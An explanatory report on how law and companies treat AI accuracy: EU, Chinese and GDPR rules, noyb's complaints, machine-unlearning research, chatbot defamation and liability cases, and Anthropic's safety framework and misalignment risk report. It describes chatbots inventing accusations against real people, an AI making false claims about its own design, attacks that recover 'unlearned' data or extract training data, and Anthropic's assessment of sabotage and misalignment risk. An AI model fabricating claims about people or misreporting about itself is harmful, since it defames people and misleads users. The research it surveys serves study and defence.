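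The governments' phrase is hard to apply. If each extra round of checking removes half of the remaining errors, a company can always reduce errors further by paying for another round. GSA's final clause uses "reasonable efforts", which at least lets a company weigh the cost. The rest of Article 10 is more practical because an examiner can ask for evidence of each activity it requires. Companies must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, take measures to prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

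Article 15 covers the accuracy of the system itself. The system must maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the supplier measured it. The supplier therefore commits to a level of performance, although it chooses the number. A company that sells software for detecting skin cancer could declare that the software finds 90% of melanomas in a named set of photos, and a hospital could repeat the test. The Act sets no minimum, so a regulator would still have to decide whether 90% is appropriate.

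Technical standards are supposed to fill in these details. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's official journal. The standards were originally due in April 2025. That June, Davenport (2025), who convenes one of the groups drafting them, still introduced the topic with the Act's wording in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The standards bodies later adopted a faster procedure and aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

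The delay was a main reason for postponing the rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most duties for high-risk systems would have begun. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. No supplier has to comply with Article 10 or 15 yet, so nobody knows how strictly regulators will interpret "the best extent possible".

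### China's draft and final rules

China's internet regulator included a similar requirement in its April 2023 draft rules for generative AI services but dropped it from the final version in July.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
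| Prohibited output | Providers must retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Providers must promptly stop it and correct the problem, for example by retraining |

The final rules still forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, however hard the provider tried to prevent it. The regulator therefore seems to have softened the accuracy requirement because of the technology's limits, rather than from a general preference for lenient wording.

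In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a test in which at least 90% of a model's answers must be acceptable. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger collection. An outsider could check this performance commitment, but the questions mostly concern forbidden content, so a model could pass and still get many people's birthdays wrong.

### The accuracy principle in data protection law

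European legislators made no similar concession for personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires this data to be accurate. Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, data that is inaccurate given what they use it for. People can demand the correction of false data about themselves. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

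The first requirement is absolute, while the second depends on what is reasonable. The difference rarely matters for an ordinary database, because a bank with the wrong address for a customer can find the entry and change it. A language model has no entry to change, so it matters a great deal whether a company that has taken every reasonable step still breaks the law when the model gives a false answer.

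The purpose of the processing also matters. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, defends the approach of the data protection authorities in Hamburg and the UK, which focus on a system's outputs, its purpose and what the company tells users more than on what is inside the model. On this view, an invented detail might be harmless in a short story but unlawful in a background check. A general-purpose chatbot is hard to classify because people use it for both.

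### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed its first accuracy complaint against OpenAI in April 2024. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for noyb's founder, Max Schrems, who confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure in the complaint. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would also block accurate information about him.

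A lawyer for noyb told Fortune that a system without accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". Applied literally, this would stop every current chatbot from answering questions about people, including questions about politicians that it usually gets right. But the lawyer was right that technical difficulty alone does not excuse a company from the law. If it did, companies could avoid their duties by choosing a design that makes compliance impossible.

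The second complaint concerned a much more harmful error. A Norwegian man who had never been a public figure asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had never been accused of a crime. However, he does have three sons, and the answer named his home town, so a neighbour who read it could have believed it.

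The model may have learned the true details from text about the man or guessed them, or earlier messages in the chat may have influenced the answer. The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots and did not have the full chat history. According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was switched off and the answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but the group had not published evidence of this.

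In its complaint, noyb asks the regulator to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the false output and adjust the model so that its answers about the man are accurate. noyb argues that OpenAI broke the law because the answer was false and OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to ensure accuracy. It doesn't identify a reasonable step that OpenAI failed to take, so the argument works only if the duty to be accurate is absolute. noyb also points to OpenAI's warning that its output "may not always be accurate", which it treats as an admission that the model cannot comply.

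ChatGPT has since stopped repeating the story. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb attributes this to web search and suspects that the cause of the false answer remains. Both could be true, since searching the web doesn't change the model.

### What regulators and courts have decided

No regulator has decided either complaint. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its main EU establishment in February 2024. The Austrian authority tried to settle the birthday complaint and then sent it to Ireland, where it reached a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending in October 2026, nearly two and a half years after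 noyb filed it. In the Norwegian case, noyb argued that Norway could act alone because OpenAI makes its decisions in the United States. That complaint is now in Ireland too, and noyb lists it as pending.

The closest thing to an official answer came in May 2024 from a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities. The task force found that OpenAI's warnings to users help prevent misunderstandings but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*. It also noted that OpenAI suggests that people ask for erasure when it cannot correct data, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. The task force called its views preliminary and did not specify what would be sufficient.

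Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024. The violations listed in ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) include training without a legal basis, unclear privacy information and missing age checks, but not inaccurate output. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine because Ireland had become the lead authority before Italy issued it. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR.

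*Establish, Then Escape*, a commentary on the judgment, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If it cannot, nobody may be able to punish violations from ChatGPT's launch. This problem should not arise for errors that a model still makes.

Regulators have achieved more through pressure than through penalties. After Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission also prefers early discussions with companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes five years of these discussions, with separate chapters on transparency, legal basis, children and other subjects, but none on accuracy.

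The complaints could also depend on the preliminary legal question of whether a hallucinated statement about a person is personal data at all. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The murder story would probably count as personal data, because it answered a factual question and included a date, a place and a prison sentence.

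German courts have acted faster on particular false statements. One ordered Google to stop spreading false claims from its AI search summaries, though Google told Connor, of the broadcaster DW, that it would appeal. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a Hamburg court held xAI liable for a false claim its chatbot Grok had posted about an association. These rulings concern specific statements, so a court can recognise a breach without deciding how accurate a chatbot must be in general. The company still has to find a way to stop its model from repeating the statement.

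### Why a company cannot simply delete a fact

During training, software slightly adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text. A large model has billions of these numbers, and the same ones help it produce many different facts, so no single weight contains a fact such as a person's birthday.

A model may give a false answer because it learned a false statement from a website, or because it learned nothing relevant and guessed. If it guessed, there is no false record to remove. Deleting documents about the person could even make guessing more likely, because the correct date would appear less often in the training data. Pesch (2025), in a submission to a German consultation, notes that models can invent false information even about people who never appear in the training data.

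The most thorough way to remove data is to delete the documents and train the model again. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of processor time to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. At an assumed $2 an hour, one retraining would cost about $62 million. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They split the data into parts, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' predictions, so a deletion required retraining only one model. This made deletion 4.6 times faster on a set of shopping records but only 1.4 times faster on ImageNet.

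Developers regularly train new models, so a company could promise to leave a person's documents out of the next one. It can keep this commitment about its training process, though the person may wait months. Leaving the documents out would not guarantee that the information never appears in the model's output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) explains that a model can produce similar information from other documents, from what a user types, or by combining general patterns.

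Approximate unlearning tries to avoid retraining. The developer takes the finished model and trains it further, making the unwanted text less likely while preserving its other abilities. A simple version looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where each $L$ measures how badly the model predicts a set of texts and $\lambda$ determines how much weight the texts to be retained receive. If $\lambda$ is too small, the model loses useful abilities. If it is too large, the unwanted text survives.

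In *TOFU* (2024), Maini and colleagues tested such methods by training models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then trying to make the models forget some of them. Because the authors were invented, the researchers could compare the resulting models with models that had never learned about them. None of the standard methods they tried was effective.

Even when unlearning seems to work, the information may still be in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues took models that had undergone unlearning and rounded their weights to four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's usefulness, models retained an average of 21% of the "forgotten" knowledge before rounding and 83% after. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from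 Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the forgotten facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on forgotten facts left out of the retraining.

Both attacks require access to the weights, which ChatGPT's users do not have. Unlearning might therefore be good enough to stop a chatbot from repeating a statement, but if a company called this deletion, its own engineers could disprove the claim. Later methods are more robust but require a lot of computing power. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the unlearned version. The copy resisted such attacks about as well as a model retrained without the data, but the method used 60% to 80% of the computing power of full retraining.

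Schrems wanted the date corrected. Researchers can edit individual facts in a model's weights, but *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that these edits often leave related facts unchanged. An edited model might give the right birthday and the wrong age. On the paper's test, putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than the editing methods. Web search seems to have fixed the Norwegian man's problem in a similar way. With either approach, the model can still give the old answer when the software does not supply the new fact.

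An output filter is quick and cheap to add but, as with copyrighted text, it tends to block too much or too little. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people share. OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. A filter on Schrems's name would also miss descriptions such as "the founder of noyb". OpenAI could test how often the filter lets his wrong birthday through, but the filter would not supply the correct date.

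### When is a model anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, and a company would have nothing to delete from a model that contained no personal data. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board whether a finished model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous.

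Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities must decide case by case whether an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They should also examine the developer's documents, for example on how it limited personal data in training and how well the model resists the latest attacks.

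This makes anonymity testable. A model would fail an absolute standard if one email address ever appeared in an answer. Under the board's test, a developer can try to extract a sample of records and report how often the attempts succeed. Such evidence can persuade a court. In the German copyright case *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), judges in Munich compared original texts with a model's answers to simple prompts and concluded that the model had memorised the texts and contained copies of them.

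The board did not say what number counts as insignificant. Suppose a developer tests an attack on the records of 10,000 randomly chosen people and extracts none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If the training data describe a million people, up to 300 of them could be exposed to that attack. Authorities might disagree about whether this is insignificant, especially if the records were medical.

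The result also depends on the attack. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text, some of it copied from its training data, including people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. The model released training data about 150 times as often under this attack as in normal use, so a developer that had tested only ordinary questions would have badly underestimated the risk. Differential privacy also covers attacks nobody has tried yet, but its guarantee applies only to individual records.

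The board's test concerns the extraction of data about people in the training set, not how often a model invents information about them. A model could therefore pass the test and still state Schrems's date of birth incorrectly.

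## Air Canada's chatbot and how courts treat wrong answers and disclaimers

European regulators have not yet decided whether OpenAI breaks the law when ChatGPT gives false answers about people, but courts and tribunals elsewhere have begun to rule on chatbots' errors. The best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was about the price of two plane tickets. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 because its chatbot had misinformed a customer.

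### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

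The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated the policy correctly. An Air Canada employee admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to this link. Before the tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that its contract terms protected it.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected these arguments. Denying liability implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another. Because the airline also failed to supply the contract terms, the decision leaves open whether such terms could protect a company. Low asked whether they would have held up against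 a consumer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a lawyers' mailing list.

Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The company must take "reasonable care to ensure their representations are accurate and not misleading". Because this duty does not require guaranteed accuracy, a company could in principle give a wrong answer and still win by showing that it had tested its chatbot properly. Air Canada gave no evidence of testing and did not tell the tribunal what sort of chatbot it used, so the decision offers other companies little idea of how much testing is enough.

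The chatbot may not have been a language model. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies' chatbots still picked from answers that employees had written. A company can permanently correct a prewritten answer, but a language model that usually states the policy correctly may still occasionally get it wrong. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on Barry Sookman's blog, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes the decision as low-level and "rather superficially analyzed".

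The award contains two mistakes. Moffatt's tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, or C$1,640.36 in total, but the decision gives the total as C$1,630.36. It also overstates one of the discounted fares by C$10. Moffatt should have received C$670.88 in damages, before interest and fees, instead of C$650.88. A standard of reasonable care allows for some errors, because even careful people make them.

### A false accusation that nobody believed

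In May 2025, a court in Georgia considered how careful OpenAI had been to prevent errors, and this time the company won. Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT correctly summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the document instead, it replied that it could not open links. After two more attempts, it told him that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. ChatGPT had invented the accusation, and Riehl realised within 90 minutes that it was false, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

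Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes much of the order.

Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it. OpenAI had repeatedly warned Riehl that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and he knew from experience that it could produce "flat-out fictional responses". In the same conversation, ChatGPT had also responded that it could not read the document.

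Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading". He argued that releasing a product known to hallucinate was itself negligent. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's knowledge that its model sometimes errs did not show that it knew this particular statement was false.

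Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had not first asked for a retraction.

OpenAI won against a weak claim, so it is risky to generalise from the result. The only person known to have read the accusation did not believe it and knew the product's faults. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a similar claim would also struggle in England, where the law requires serious harm to reputation. Eric Goldman's blog notes another difficulty with the fault ground, which is that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which a court judges it, while a smaller developer may be unable to afford the same precautions.

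Walters had a good reply to the argument about warnings. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The preface does not stop people from repeating the story, and the person harmed by the story never agreed to the warning. Cason's ruling does not really resolve this point, because Riehl did not repeat the accusation.

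A lawsuit in California could test what happens when a user does believe ChatGPT. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If he proves this, OpenAI could not argue that nobody was misled, but it could still argue that he should have heeded its warnings.

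### The rulings of 2026

In the Munich case over its AI search summaries, Google also argued that users know AI can be wrong, and lost. When someone typed a publishing house's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

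Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to blindly trust AI-generated information. LG München I (2026) held that a speaker is still responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It applied a rule about newspapers, which are liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The AI summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed if everyone had to check every link.

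Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds that the false statement in Google's summary was ordinary, but the court's theory of liability was unusual. German courts had generally held search engines liable for other people's web pages only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the summary as Google's own statement, partly because it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. German law lets people stop a false statement about them regardless of fault, so the publishers did not have to prove that Google had been careless. They would generally have to prove at least negligence to get damages.

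The court considered whether Google's duty to check a summary might begin only when someone complains. It did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and a similar summary still appeared eight days later. The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google has said it will appeal, so a higher court may disagree.

In July, a US judge ruled that Google's warnings were not enough to dismiss a defamation claim. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products made 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including that he had a criminal record and that women had accused him of sexual assault. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court wrote that the court could not yet tell how prominent the warnings were, what they said, or whether people who asked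 about Starbuck saw them. The Georgia court had ruled for OpenAI only after both sides gathered evidence on such questions. Delaware law also does not require Starbuck to prove that readers believed the statements.

Google could still win, because at this stage Starbuck only had to show that his claim could possibly succeed. Adams even accepted for now that Google's AI might have been right when it told Starbuck that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias". Those statements are poor evidence, because a language model has no record of other people's conversations unless the software gives it one, and its statements about its own design are no more reliable than its explanations of its answers.

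Starbuck's letters to Google are a better argument. He wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first statement in the lawsuit dates from 14 August. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, Google knew about specific errors, not just a general risk. The case against OpenAI had no such evidence, and a general warning to users does not explain why a company failed to act on a specific complaint. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on that case.

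Disclaimers still protect developers in some cases, but a company can no longer assume that they are enough. Its position is strongest if it can prove that the reader saw and understood the warning and did not rely on the answer. It is weaker if the warning was hard to find, if readers believed and repeated the statement, or if the company ignored a complaint. Tedone adds that warnings may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more. Making an assistant more accurate could therefore weaken the protection its warnings give the developer, since users would have less reason to check its answers.

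### One sentence under four rules

Business customers usually rely on a contract, and its wording can make a promise about AI stricter or weaker than a duty of reasonable care. Suppose a vendor writes "Our assistant gives accurate answers" in its brochure, and the assistant then gives a customer a wrong answer.

| How the law treats the promise | Is one wrong answer a breach? | What the dispute turns on |
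|---|---|---|
| Express warranty, a factual promise that is part of the bargain | Yes, if the sentence means "always accurate" | What "accurate" means |
| Puffery, or vague praise that binds no one | No | Whether the claim is specific enough to rely on |
| Sale "as is" | Only if the sentence survives as an express warranty | Whether the brochure is part of the contract |
| Duty to use reasonable efforts to give accurate answers | Not by itself | What the vendor did to prevent errors |

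In the United States, the rules on express warranties come mainly from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. A seller who states a fact about goods creates an express warranty if the statement becomes part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "guarantee". Courts disagree about how far the code applies to software that customers use online, but they also enforce factual promises under ordinary contract law.

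If the assistant is right 94% of the time, the customer's case depends on how a court interprets the brochure. If the court reads it as promising that every answer is accurate, one screenshot of a wrong answer proves a breach. If the court reads it as promising that answers are usually accurate, the customer has to show that 94% is too low, and the brochure gives no figure to compare it with.

The vendor would probably reply that the sentence is puffery. No sensible buyer would treat "the smartest assistant you will ever meet" as a fact, so that phrase is clearly puffery, whereas "95% of answers to the questions in Annex A will be correct" clearly is not. "Accurate answers" falls in between, and courts could reasonably disagree about it.

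In the 1893 English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, the company argued that its advertisement was mere puffery. The advertisement promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the company's remedy as directed, and said the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show that it was sincere. When a customer caught influenza, the Court of Appeal made the company pay. The company could not prevent influenza, but anyone could tell when it owed the money. Microsoft's promise to cover its customers' copyright costs works in a similar way.

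Vague wording helps a seller in contract law because the customer has difficulty proving that the seller broke the promise. It can hurt the seller in advertising law, at least under Commissioner Ferguson's rule in the IntelliVision case, which requires the seller to have evidence for every reasonable meaning of a vague claim. A vendor could defeat a customer's contract claim over the word "accurate" and still face action from the FTC.

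Selling a product "as is" normally excludes implied warranties, which the law adds automatically, such as a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. The phrase does not by itself cancel an express warranty. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a court reads the express warranty and the disclaimer as consistent where it reasonably can, and otherwise the warranty prevails. However, many contracts also include a clause saying that they contain the whole agreement, which can keep promises made in a brochure out of the contract and leave the customer with a claim for misrepresentation at best. British consumers have more protection, because digital content they pay for must match its description and the seller cannot exclude that duty.

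A duty to make efforts, like the one GSA adopted, makes the vendor's conduct matter more than the answer. Lawyers often negotiate over whether to require "best" or "reasonable" efforts, but the difference depends on the court. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), an English judge suggested that reasonable endeavours probably require only one reasonable course of action, while best endeavours require all of them. In a 2017 merger case, Delaware's Supreme Court interpreted both "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" as requiring all reasonable steps. A vendor that tests its assistant before release might have done enough if one reasonable step is sufficient, but if all are required, the customer could ask why it did not also monitor live answers.

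### When the advertisement and the small print disagree

Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* criticizes developers for attracting users with grandiose claims and then disclaiming nearly everything in the warranty section. Walters similarly accused OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as a research tool despite knowing it could hallucinate. In its terms, by contrast, OpenAI tells users not to rely on its output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", according to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the US think tank AEI. In court, OpenAI went further and described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool", according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*.

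These positions are in tension, but a court could reconcile them because researchers are used to checking their sources. LexisNexis created a sharper conflict when it denied promising perfection and then advertised "100% hallucination-free" citations. If a court took the advertisement to mean that every cited case supports the answer, a customer could argue that the specific promise should prevail over the general caution.

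A disclaimer would be more useful to customers if it restated the advertised claim with its limits instead of retracting it. For example, a vendor could explain that its software has checked that each cited case exists but not whether the case supports the answer, so that a lawyer knows what still needs checking.

### Should developers pay for every error?

Some critics want developers, or the companies that use their systems, to be liable no matter how careful they were. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that US courts should hold AI companies accountable for the harm their chatbots cause. In *You can't blame the AI*, Heaton (2026) summarises an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that an AI agent acts on behalf of whoever deploys it. A company would be liable for inaccuracies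 in summaries written by people it hired, so they think it should also be liable when it uses software to write them.

The economic case for strict liability is that it makes the party best able to reduce errors pay for them. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions a month, and one answer in 10,000 costs someone $500, for a total of $50,000 in harm a month. A checking program that costs $20,000 a month would prevent half of that harm, or $25,000. A developer that has to pay for every error will buy the program. A developer liable only for negligence will buy it if it expects a court to consider the program part of reasonable care. Walters's failure to prove any standard of care shows that a court is far from certain to do so.

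The main objection to strict liability is that it could close a service that users value at far more than the harm it causes. In the same example, if the developer earns only $30,000 a month from the assistant, strict liability will make it close the service, because the program and the remaining errors would cost $45,000 a month. The developer could raise its price, but that is difficult for a free product. Cason had a similar concern, writing that under Walters's theory a developer could not operate a language model without facing liability for its mistakes, "no matter the care it took".

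AEI's article defends the Georgia ruling because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors, and gives journalists a reason to check what a chatbot tells them. This argument is convincing when the user is the one at risk and can easily check the answer, but much less so for someone like Walters or the Munich publishers, who cannot check what a chatbot tells strangers. LG München I also pointed out that the publishers cannot sue the cited websites for a claim those websites never made. Strict liability is therefore easier to justify when an error harms an outsider than when it harms a user who ignored a clear warning.

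US courts are considering strict liability for chatbots as defective products, though mostly in cases about psychological harm or suicide rather than factual errors. In May 2025 a federal court allowed such a claim to proceed against Character Technologies over the death of a 14-year-old boy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The National Law Review describes a group of California cases that make similar claims against OpenAI.

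The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not have helped Moffatt, whose loss was purely financial, or Walters, whose complaint was about his reputation.

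The Munich injunction is a narrower remedy because it forbids particular false statements and does not make Google pay for every error. It still imposes an absolute commitment, and no filter can guarantee that a model will never repeat a statement in other words. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. However, German courts impose such fines only if the company was at fault, so Google could defend itself by showing what it had done to prevent a repetition.

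## Anthropic's claim of low risk and METR's review of it

Courts usually judge an AI system's false answer after it has harmed someone. The companies that build the most advanced models also make commitments about harms too large to address only after they happen, such as a model helping a terrorist make a biological weapon or sabotaging research meant to keep later models safe. These commitments appear in the companies' safety frameworks, which state which dangerous abilities a company tests for, what protections it will add if a model has them, and who decides whether to release the model.

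### From a promise to stop to a promise to report

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. Later versions of the policy described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

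This commitment was absolute, because one model without adequate measures would break it. Unlike a promise that a model will never hallucinate, the promise to pause was technically possible to keep, since a company can always stop training. The promise of "acceptable levels" was harder to guarantee, because no test could establish that the measures were good enough.

Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, changed the main commitments.

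| Subject | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safety measures are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic delays in narrower circumstances, such as when it leads its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant |
| The strongest protections | Requirements for Anthropic, whatever others do | Largely recommendations for the whole industry, with a roadmap of Anthropic's own goals |
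| Evidence | Assessments of individual models | A report on the risk from all its models every three to six months |

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He pointed to other decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards and the delayed release of its model Mythos.

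Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety before revenue, but they do not replace the old promise to pause, which a customer or regulator could at least have accused Anthropic of breaking. Under version 3, a missing report is an obvious breach, but Anthropic could publish every report on time while its models became more dangerous.

Anthropic has also rewritten two of its danger thresholds since February. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He also thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it was harmless.

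### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July, including the unreleased Model 2. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". It defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if the computation could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic wrote for the model. Full understanding might require tools that do not exist yet, so Anthropic has to infer misalignment from indirect evidence.

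The rating was previously lower. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) used nearly the same words. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The definition also narrowed, since the February rating covered innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations and the August rating, according to Mowshowitz, excludes them.

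Anthropic's argument consists of several claims, most of which it expresses in words rather than numbers.

| Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to cause harm covertly | Unlikely to be strong | Tests of what the models can do |
| Known misalignment | Low expected harm | Observed misbehaviour, mostly in the course of trying to complete a task |
| Unknown, severe misalignment in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, the training process and alignment tests |
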